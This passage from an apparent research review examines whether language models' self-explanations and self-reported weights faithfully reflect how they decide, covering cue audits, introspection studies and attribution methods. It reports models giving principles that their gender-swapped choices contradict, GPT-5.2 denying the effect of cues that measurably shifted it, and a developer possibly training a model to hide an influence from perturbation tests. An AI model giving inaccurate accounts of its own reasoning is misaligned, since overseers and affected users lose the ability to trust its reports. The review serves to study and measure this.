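| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
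| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition. The term is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, and some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

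Explanations were more useful when the model was more confident. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points when it reported high confidence, and by only 3 points in the rare cases when it reported low confidence. Longer reasoning didn't help much. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user produced a higher gain than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

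### How much depends on self-knowledge?

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it was unrelated to how the model reached its answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the gains were 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the borrowed ones.

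A model's own explanations were better than borrowed ones in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But borrowed explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it doesn't require such knowledge.

Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect that a changed detail would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any good argument for the original answer could have this effect.

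A model's own explanation can help predict its answer to a similar case. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in an entry-level job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. In a second version of the case, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's second answer correctly when given that model's explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

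This doesn't require strict introspection, meaning access to the computation behind a particular prediction. A model that generally treats a short time in the job as the main risk is likely to mention it whenever someone asks about an employee like this one.

### Swapping the victims' genders

The gain was lowest on the moral dilemmas, the dataset closest to moral judgement. It averaged 6% across the 18 models, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. A 6% gain would raise a predictor's accuracy from 75% to 76.5%, for example. Several small models, including all the Gemma 3 models, had clearly negative gains on the dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30%, so an observer would have predicted its choices better without reading its explanations. The advantage of a model's own explanation over a borrowed one also shrank, to 0.9 points.

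In one dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that the car should keep to its path instead of deliberately steering into pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against actively causing direct harm.

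The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both models now chose to swerve, so the men died again. Continuing straight was still the passive option, so neither model had followed its stated principle in both versions.

This pair of cases doesn't prove that gender decided the verdicts, because each model answered each version only once. In another dilemma that differed only in gender, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. If its choice about the barrier was arbitrary too, its two answers could have differed by chance. But the explanation would still be wrong, because it presented a principle as the reason for an arbitrary choice. Asking each model about each version many times would show whether gender had an effect.

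Across all the datasets, the researchers found little sign that the models' explanations mainly hid the influence of sex or race. When the models predicted incomes, for example, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. The explanations seem to have been less accurate about how the models used ordinary, relevant facts.

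### Cues that push in both directions

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) also used planted cues, but in matched pairs. In its main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old people. The groups differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality, and each has one to ten members.

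The researchers presented each choice without a cue, with a cue that favoured one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. One type of cue was a sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name. Others cited a survey, appealed to emotion or gave three examples of saving the smaller group. The researchers tested five models with and without reasoning. They also adapted the method to the existing benchmarks BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday conflicts between values.

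| Task | Average shift with a cue | Average change when repeated without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

The shifts are far too large to be noise. They also suggest that planted cues are still useful, at least for these models, although GPT-5.2 shifted by only 7 points on the task of saving lives.

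Testing both directions revealed influences that testing only one would miss. In about 40% of the conditions on saving lives and BBQ where a model had no detectable preference, one cue had a significantly stronger effect than its opposite. Some cues backfired, pushing the model away from the group they favoured. This happened in 17.7% of the significant shifts on saving lives and 10.5% of those on BBQ, but almost never on DailyDilemmas.

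With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 saved the old group 42% of the time when given no cue. This fell to 11% when the user preferred the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user preferred the old. In a separate test of this cue, the researchers reworded it in ten ways, and every version shifted the model's choices away from the user's preference.

Reasoning changed which cues were effective. In questions about saving lives, it made models much less sensitive to the user's preferences and emotional appeals, but it more than tripled the effect of the three examples. In their reasoning, models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. The reasoning also suggested that some cues backfired because models discussed fairness or discrimination and then overcorrected. A faithful explanation would have to mention this overcorrection, even though the model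 rejected the cue.

### When a denial is false

Blandfort and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with reasoning turned off, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their decision and whether it had affected their choice. Another language model classified the replies. This table leaves out the few replies that were unclear or didn't identify the cue:

| Model and task | What the cue did | Trials | Admitted an effect | Identified the cue but denied an effect |
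|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | Backfired | 2,700 | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Backfired | 2,400 | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | Worked as intended | 900 | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Worked as intended | 900 | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek, saving lives | Backfired | 100 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek, saving lives | Worked as intended | 5,800 | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek, BBQ | Worked as intended | 4,500 | 50.1% | 47.0% |

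When a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue but denied its effect in 78% of trials. Nearly all of these trials (5,100 of 5,200) came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek acknowledged in most of its 100 trials that the cue had pushed it the other way, but those trials all used the same combination of groups and cue.

Many of the denials could be true, because the researchers established the effect for each set of 100 trials, not for each trial. In the example about age, the cue lowered the share of choices for the old from 42% to 26%. It must have changed at least 16 of every 100 choices, but the other 84 could have been the same without it, so GPT-5.2 could have truthfully denied an effect in 84% of those trials.

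The two denials the researchers quote are probably true. In one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it ignored a rumour that people prefer to save the elderly, and chose the other group because it was larger, with three people instead of two. In the other, it gave the same reason for saving seven people instead of six. Without any cue, GPT-5.2 chose the larger group in more than 95% of comparisons like these.

The BBQ results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2 reported an effect in 79% of trials when the cue had worked as intended, but in only 25% when it had backfired. If its reports followed the cue's actual influence, the direction of the effect shouldn't matter. The cues that backfired might have had much smaller effects. If not, GPT-5.2's reports seem to have missed the cue's influence more often when it backfired. A stronger test would repeat each choice many times with and without the cue, and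 compare the model's report with the measured effect on that choice.

### Useful on average, wrong in a particular case

The results of the two studies are compatible, because an explanation can help an observer predict a model's choices on average and still omit the influence that decided a particular choice.

Suppose a predictor gets 75 of 100 similar cases right without an explanation. The explanation corrects 12 of its 25 errors but causes four new ones, so the predictor now gets 83 right. The gain is the net reduction of 8 errors divided by the original 25, or 0.32, which is among the better results in Mayne's study. The explanation misled the predictor in the four cases it newly got wrong, perhaps by leaving out a decisive factor.

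Another difference is that Mayne and colleagues changed the facts of a case, such as a patient's age, while Blandfort and colleagues kept the facts the same and added a remark. If GPT-5.2 says it saved the larger group because more people would live, that explanation will help predict its choices when the group sizes change, but not when the user expresses a preference for older people.

In the doctor's case, a language model's explanation might correctly suggest that removing the inheritance would change the verdict, but omit that the user's opening remark also affected it. The explanation could help someone predict similar cases, but it would give the doctor an incomplete answer about why the verdict went against him.

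### Training models to name what influenced them

Ordinary training may already improve explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a family of open models whose makers published versions from successive stages of training. The gain stayed flat or fell during training on large amounts of text. It generally rose during later training to follow instructions and solve problems, and reached 34% for the largest model.

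Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to mention what had influenced their answers. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model might instead answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should then mention "secretly", because that word changed the answer.

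The researchers inserted either a random word like this or a hint, such as a statement that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. The reward for each explanation was

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it mentioned the insertion and the answer had changed} \\ 1 & \text{if it left out the insertion and the answer hadn't changed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and reinforcement learning made those with higher rewards more likely. The insertion had changed the answer in exactly half of the examples, so always mentioning it would earn an average reward of only 0.5, as would never mentioning it.

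To measure the results, the researchers calculated the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose that an insertion changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and that the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is

$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.6$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that the model mentioned an insertion exactly when it mattered, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

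Cheah and colleagues first used supervised training to teach two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to answer yes or no when asked whether a random word had changed their answer. The correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But learning to recognise the words' influence didn't lead the models to mention the words in their explanations.

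Reinforcement learning on random words raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The reported correlations for hints are higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, but the paper gives the same figures, to three decimal places, for supervised training. This may be a copying mistake, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

The improvement carried over to questions from datasets not used in training, with correlations of up to 0.69. It carried over much less to a new type of insertion. After training on random words, Llama had a correlation of 0.18 when tested with hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model improved on random words after training on hints. A model trained to disclose a user's opinion may therefore still leave out other influences, such as the order of the answers.

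An important weakness of the method is that the researchers determined which insertions changed the answer before training and didn't update those labels, although training can change how a model answers. They warn that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions moving toward the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about the final test, describing it first as a comparison with the trained model's current decisions and later as a comparison with the original model's. If the test uses the original model's decisions, a trained model could score well by mentioning something that no longer influences it.

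The reward also covers only the inserted word or hint. An explanation could mention "secretly" when it should, invent everything else and still earn the full reward. Explanations became shorter after training, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention it by accident but may leave out useful context. The researchers found no sign that models were copying large parts of the prompt to avoid missing the insertion. They didn't measure whether the models became worse at the tasks, and they didn't test larger models or moral dilemmas.

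### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that researchers can test self-explanations in the usual way. They have three main objections to tests that change the input and look for a change in the answer:

- Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer may change by chance.
- Their answers can depend on trivial details of wording, such as a comma. An edit may therefore change the answer for reasons unrelated to the fact that the researcher meant to change.
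- An edited text may be unnatural. The model might refuse to answer it, or ignore the missing information and rely on general knowledge.

These are good reasons to add controls, but not to stop testing, and Mayne and colleagues' study includes several such controls. To measure the effect of chance, they asked Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B the same questions many times, then calculated the gain of an ideal predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question. That gain would be 78% for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, while the explanations achieved about 35% for both, so randomness can account for only part of the shortfall.

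They also tried three versions of the instructions with Qwen 3 32B, and the gain varied only between 26% and 30%. They paired cases already in their datasets because a method that edits one fact at a time had produced unnatural cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also weaken their own point about general knowledge. They accept that if an explanation names a feature and the answer stays the same without it, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The test can therefore reveal a model's ability to answer from general knowledge, though the doctor with two reasons against him shows that an unchanged answer isn't conclusive evidence of unfaithfulness. They set simulatability aside in a footnote because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't explain why a test based on prediction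 would fail.

This reply is weaker for moral judgements than for medical ones. Mayne and colleagues tested different instructions only on heart disease, cancer and income. They used a program to generate their moral dilemmas instead of taking them from existing cases. The average gain was 6%, so a small distortion in the test could matter more than it would for the diabetes cases.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. For example, a language model could list the patient's consent and the doctor's inheritance as arguments for each side and leave the verdict to a person, who could weigh them without knowing how the model had produced them. But Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation of a model's decision. When the model gives the verdict, its explanation therefore still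 has to pass a faithfulness test.

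## Can a language model report how much weight it gives each factor?

A language model usually explains itself in sentences, which are hard to compare with a feature-weighted model's numerical weights. Asking the language model for weights too allows a closer comparison. The doctor model, for example, displays +1.5 for consent and −2.0 for financial gain, and a language model might report 60 and −80 for the same two factors. Researchers can then estimate the language model's actual weights from its choices and check how well they match the ones it reported. The feature-weighted model would pass this test automatically, because it computes its predictions from the weights it displays.

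### Weights that common sense can't supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report how much weight they give each factor. A model could guess that it ordinarily favours quiet homes from knowing that most people do, so the researchers trained new preferences into the models, with random weights on the factors.

They invented 100 agents, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Jason Bourne between vacuum systems. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum, after the researchers had rescaled the attributes to make their ranges comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height. If condo A has more floor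 area than condo B by half the possible range, and a higher ceiling by a fifth of the range, the difference in their scores is

$$-60 \times 0.5 + 90 \times 0.2 = -12$$

If the other three attributes are equal, Macbeth takes condo B.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers estimated the weights behind these choices with a logistic regression, the same kind of model as in the doctor example. The estimated weights correlated with the agents' random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences.

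In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked only how heavily they weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. Because the conversations were separate, the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each agent and compared them with the estimated weights. As a control, they asked the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices, the same questions.

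In a second round of fine-tuning, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new agents for whom they had not trained in any preferences, so the models had to use weights they already had.

| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the trained-in weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
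| Trained-in weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the models already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the models already had, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense can't explain the reports on the trained-in weights. Even perfect reports would not have reached a correlation of 1, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

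### A high correlation with a wrong sign

A correlation over a whole set of weights can hide an error on the one that matters. Suppose that a language model judges cases like the doctor's, and that a positive weight makes it more likely to support him. These numbers are invented:

| Feature | Estimated weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | 90 | 80 |
| Terminal illness | 60 | 70 |
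| Family's agreement | 30 | 40 |
| Financial gain | −30 | 20 |
| Pressure from relatives | −80 | −90 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.94, but the report has the wrong sign on financial gain. When the patient consents and none of the other features are present, the inheritance lowers the estimated score from 90 to 60. According to the report, it raises the score from 80 to 100, in the doctor's favour.

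Adding the same number to every reported weight also leaves the correlation unchanged. If the model reported 85, 70, 55, 25 and 0, each half the estimated weight plus 40, the correlation would be exactly 1, but financial gain would still have the wrong sign.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how common such errors might be. If the estimated and reported weights follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the share of attributes for which they have the same sign is

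$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.54 would correspond to reporting the right sign for 68% of attributes, and 0.75 to 77%. So even after training on correct reports, the models may have reported the wrong sign for nearly a quarter of the attributes, although these would mostly be ones with small weights.

Learning the sign convention may also account for part of the improvement from training. The prompt asked "how heavily" the model had weighted each attribute but didn't explain what a negative number meant. A model that took this as a question about importance might report +80 for noise even though it preferred quiet. About half of the weights in the training examples were negative, so the examples could have taught the models the convention without improving their knowledge of their own preferences. This is a particular concern for the weights the models already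 had, because a model can often guess those from common sense.

### Naming the most important attribute

Newer models with no special training have done moderately well on an easier version of the task. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and three other models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and then named the attribute that had mattered most.

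A logistic regression fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of that model's new choices. The attribute that the model named had the most influence in the regression 61.0% of the time.

The true agreement is probably higher than 61%. Freedman and Toni looked for the attribute that most favoured the option the regression predicted. About a fifth of the time, the model chose the other option and presumably named an attribute that favoured it, so a match was unlikely. The agreement would be about 76% if only the correctly predicted choices were counted. Some of the remaining disagreements occurred when the top attributes had similar influence. In a separate analysis based on the options the models actually chose, the named attribute differed from the regression's in 42% of the cases where the top two attributes were closest in influence, but in only 11% of those where one attribute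 clearly had the most influence.

The researchers also examined 314 cases in which the regression's attribute differed from the one the model named. They removed one attribute at a time from both options and asked the model again. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore more accurate about what affected the choice, though the named attributes often had some influence too.

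### What privileged access requires

A language model's report can be accurate without coming from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone (privileged access), and it must come from a representation of those states rather than being a direct effect of them. For comparison, the paper describes a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The program could be very reliable without representing anything about itself.

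Singh and colleagues re-examined some earlier claims that language models can introspect. One claim came from an experiment with short descriptions of acts, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". The original researchers sorted the descriptions into two groups by the activity each caused inside a Llama model. They then showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label others. The model did better than chance, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activity.

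Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task, using only the embeddings of the words as they enter the network, and it matched or beat the model. When the labels had no connection with the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. On the original task, the model had probably relied on what the sentences were about.

A second experiment gave the same result. A model read a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and chose one of three answers to predict how strongly its internal processing would favour the claim or its own knowledge. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about its own knowledge and 54% about the claim. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time.

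Neither experiment involved attribute weights. Singh and colleagues call the study by Plunkett and colleagues "the most carefully controlled positive result" in this field, because nobody could guess the random weights from the question. But they add that an outsider who can watch the model's choices can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. By that stricter standard, the reports don't demonstrate privileged access. Anyone who can collect fifty choices from a model will probably learn more about its weights from a regression on those choices than from the model's report.

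It is also unclear whether the second condition is met. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have taught the model a fact about Macbeth, such as "he likes small condos", which it later retrieved without examining how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect.

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It discusses an experiment in which researchers made a model favour risky choices by adding a single fixed vector to its internal activity. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking, and Lindsey takes this as evidence that such descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

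Singh and colleagues also challenged Lindsey's best-known experiment, in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had inserted a concept into their internal activity. They couldn't test Claude, but two open models gave similar results. They added a condition in which the prompt merely told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. The models often reported an inserted thought in this condition too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

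### Correct choices before correct reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside the model. They repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models, training only small sets of added parameters called adapters, and measured two things:

- Decision performance is the correlation between the weights estimated from the model's choices and the random weights it was supposed to learn.
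- Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights estimated from its choices and the weights it reports.

A report is faithful in this sense if it matches the behaviour, even by coincidence. Atkinson and colleagues use a separate term, grounding, for when the process that produced the choices also caused the report.

The two measures improved at different times in the largest model, Qwen3 32B:

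| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained the model on reports. Between these two points, its choices improved modestly, while its reports went from nearly useless to quite accurate. Someone who checked only its choices would have missed the change in its reports.

This example is favourable because the researchers tried 15 training configurations and selected one partly for its faithfulness. With the original settings, all the Qwen models reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32B model's reports started to recover the moderate accuracy they had before training. The 4B and 8B models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their behaviour, so attributes with high reported weights tended to have low actual ones. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.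 When they tested Gemma 4, another family of open models, only some runs of the 31B model combined good choices with accurate reports, and in those runs both improved together.

Letting the 32B model reason before answering kept its reports fairly accurate throughout training, but this result comes from only one run. Reasoning might let a model imagine a few choices and infer its weights from them, much as an outside observer would.

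### A shared mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another of the 32B model's 64 layers to find out where the preferences were stored. After 3,000 training steps, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier than after 1,000. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words.

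An experiment with the 14B model, which has 40 layers, supports this idea. Training all the layers produced inaccurate reports. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate, but training only the later layers did not.

They then tested whether choices and reports used the same parts of the network. They trained small adapters for 32 new characters, once on top of the model from step 1,000 and once on top of the model from step 3,000. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured the similarity of the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

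In a more direct test, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and had the model do the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is evidence that the accurate reports came from the same stored preferences as the choices, rather than from a separate learned description of each character. It doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, since two tasks can share parts of a network without either one representing the other.

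The method also can't yet confirm that a particular report is faithful. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, and the groups differed in how long the underlying model had trained as well as in faithfulness. Among 100 characters within the model from step 1,000, where training length was the same, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only about 0.20.

### From condos to moral judgements

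No one seems to have published a version of this experiment with moral judgements. Most of the choices in these studies resemble shopping, and when researchers trained preferences into a model, they built them as weighted sums, so there were definite weights to report. A model's moral judgements may not be weighted sums. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), even a consistent ranking of values can be an artefact of averaging, because the ranking from a model's combined answers matched none of its individual sets of choices.

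The closest evidence on moral choices is less encouraging than the results for condos. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that language models endorsed in a questionnaire, such as benevolence and self-direction, with the values behind their decisions in everyday scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Asking about values in general is much vaguer than asking for the weights behind one kind of choice, which may explain some of the gap between 0.32 and the correlations that Plunkett and colleagues found.

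In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict immediately which option they would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did. Across this and three non-moral tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. However, different models' answers were more alike on the dilemmas than on any of the other tasks, so a model could often predict its own choice from what models in general would choose. The study also didn't ask for weights, and a model could predict its verdict on the doctor without being able to report how much the inheritance counted.

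A moral version of the test would also have to ensure that the report and the regression referred to the same feature. Floor area has an obvious unit, but "pressure from relatives" could mean a single remark or weeks of threats. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that the match between people's stated priorities for AI responses and their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the qualities in question. If a feature is badly defined, a language model's reported weight could therefore differ from the estimated one even if the report is accurate for the model's interpretation of the feature.

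Choosing which patient should get a kidney would be a good setting for the test because the attributes are fairly concrete. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models often chose between patients based almost entirely on one attribute. Two versions of DeepSeek, for instance, preferred the younger patient regardless of the patients' other attributes. If either version reported giving age and drinking habits equal weight, its choices would show the report was wrong.

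## What can outside analysis recover from a language model?

Researchers can also study a language model without asking it for reasons or weights. They can fit a simpler model to its answers, or examine the numbers it computes while answering and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for explaining a single prediction from the outside. Both make altered copies of the case, collect the model's output for each copy and divide the credit among the features. Suppose a researcher puts four versions of the doctor's case to a language model, many times each, and gets these invented results:

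| Explicit consent | Financial gain | Share of answers that support the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes. Consent raises support by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes after the inheritance, so its credit is 0.25. The inheritance lowers support by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes after consent, so its credit is −0.35. The credits always add up to the total change in support. Here, support starts at 0.50 with neither feature and ends at 0.50 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.40 with both.

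LIME fits a weighted sum to the copies and gives more weight to those that resemble the original. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, consent gets a coefficient of 0.20 and the inheritance gets −0.40. If each removed feature cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients are 0.13 and −0.47. The language model's answers are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's choice of weighting.

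The doctor could easily misread any of these numbers. He probably wants to know what the support would have been without the inheritance. SHAP's −0.35 suggests that it would rise from 0.40 to 0.75, but the table gives 0.90. The inheritance lowers support more when the patient has consented, and a single number per feature can't represent that difference.

With only two features, the researcher could just show him the table. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so the software usually tests a random sample, and a second run may give the features different credits. When features normally occur together, many of the copies also describe cases that would rarely happen.

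The researcher must also decide what "absent" means. Consent could be absent because the sentence mentioning it was deleted or because the patient refused, and the choice could greatly change how much credit consent receives. Finally, a developer who wanted to hide an influence could train a model to recognise odd-looking altered cases and answer them differently from real ones.

### Adding up good and bad deeds

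LIME and SHAP both describe a model's prediction as a sum of feature contributions, whether or not the model computes it that way. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a sum describes language models' judgements of people who have done two things.

The researchers started with 229 short descriptions of acts, mostly from published psychology studies. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly chose the morally better of two people, each described by one act. The researchers then converted these choices to Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Every act starts at 1,000. Each win moves points from the losing act to the winning one, and an unexpected win moves more points.

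The researchers then combined 20 of the acts into 160 profiles, each describing a person by two acts, and had the models compare those. This gave 17,134 choices between single acts and 12,000 between profiles, or 29,134 altogether. For each model, they fitted

$$E_{\text{profile}} = \alpha + \beta\,(E_1 + E_2)$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the ratings that the same model gave the two acts on their own. The sum explained 73% of the variance in the profiles' ratings on average, with a range from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. The average $\beta$ was 0.86, so profiles differed a little less than their acts would suggest.

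The errors had a pattern. The researchers compared two kinds of people: those who had done one heroic thing and one slightly wrong thing, and those who had done two slightly good things. One person might have pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car, but also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without telling the boss. Another might have given a homeless person a spare sandwich and reminded a server about an unpaid bill.

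The two groups' acts had almost the same total rating (2,119 and 2,120), so adding the ratings predicts a tie. All ten models rated the group with the heroic acts higher, by an average of 35 points (95% confidence interval 24.5 to 43.0). That group averaged 98 points above the starting value of 1,000, and the other group averaged 63 points above it.

A 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. The real preference may be stronger, because each profile took part in only 15 comparisons, which gave the ratings little chance to spread out.

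An additive explanation of these models is therefore a good summary with a systematic error. If two people have equal totals and one of them has done something heroic, the explanation will tend to underrate that person. A high overall fit doesn't rule out such an error, as with Dawes's ellipses. Researchers could correct it by adding a feature, as Agrawal's team did with their model. Here the feature might be "has done something extreme".

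### Is the extra credit real?

Zhang and colleagues checked the result in several ways. It was +35.4 points when they replaced the straight line with a curve, +40.1 when they compared only profiles whose totals were within 20 points of each other, and +36.9 when they regrouped the profiles using three people's ratings of how good or bad each act was.

Part of the 35 points could still come from the way Elo measures single acts. A rating depends on how often an act wins, not on the margin. If rescuing a baby from a fire beats every ordinary good deed, its rating will be about the same whether its strength in the models is slightly or vastly greater than theirs. The rating may therefore understate the act's strength, in which case a profile that includes it will do better than the sum of the ratings predicts, even if the models add up the true strengths.

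The researchers addressed the most obvious cases by dropping profiles with acts that had won or lost every comparison, which raised the difference to 42.6 points. But their curve was a function of the total, so a better test of this possibility would stretch each act's rating before adding the ratings together. An additive explanation with larger numbers for extreme acts might have no systematic error.

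It is also uncertain how far the result generalises to other acts, because all 160 profiles come from the same 20, only five of them heroic. The confidence interval doesn't account for this. One of the "slightly good" acts is reading tributes to veterans on Memorial Day.

The models tended to depart from the sum on the same profiles, with an average correlation of 0.57 between any two models' departures. This suggests that much of what the sum misses is a real pattern rather than noise. But all the models judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order, so a profile that happened to face weak opponents would get too high a rating from every model, which would also raise the correlation.

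Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people five comparisons between a profile with a heroic act and one with two small good deeds. In each comparison, all ten models' ratings favoured the same profile, but people chose that profile only 62% of the time, with a confidence interval (49% to 76%) that includes an even split. The extra credit for extreme acts may therefore help explain a language model's verdict without helping to predict what people would say.

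### Probes, features and interventions

Researchers need access to a language model's internal numbers to look inside it, which they have for open models but usually not for commercial ones. A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer uses these lists as input.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it mentions consent, from a language model's hidden state. If the probe does well on new texts, the hidden state contains that information in a form a simple classifier can use.

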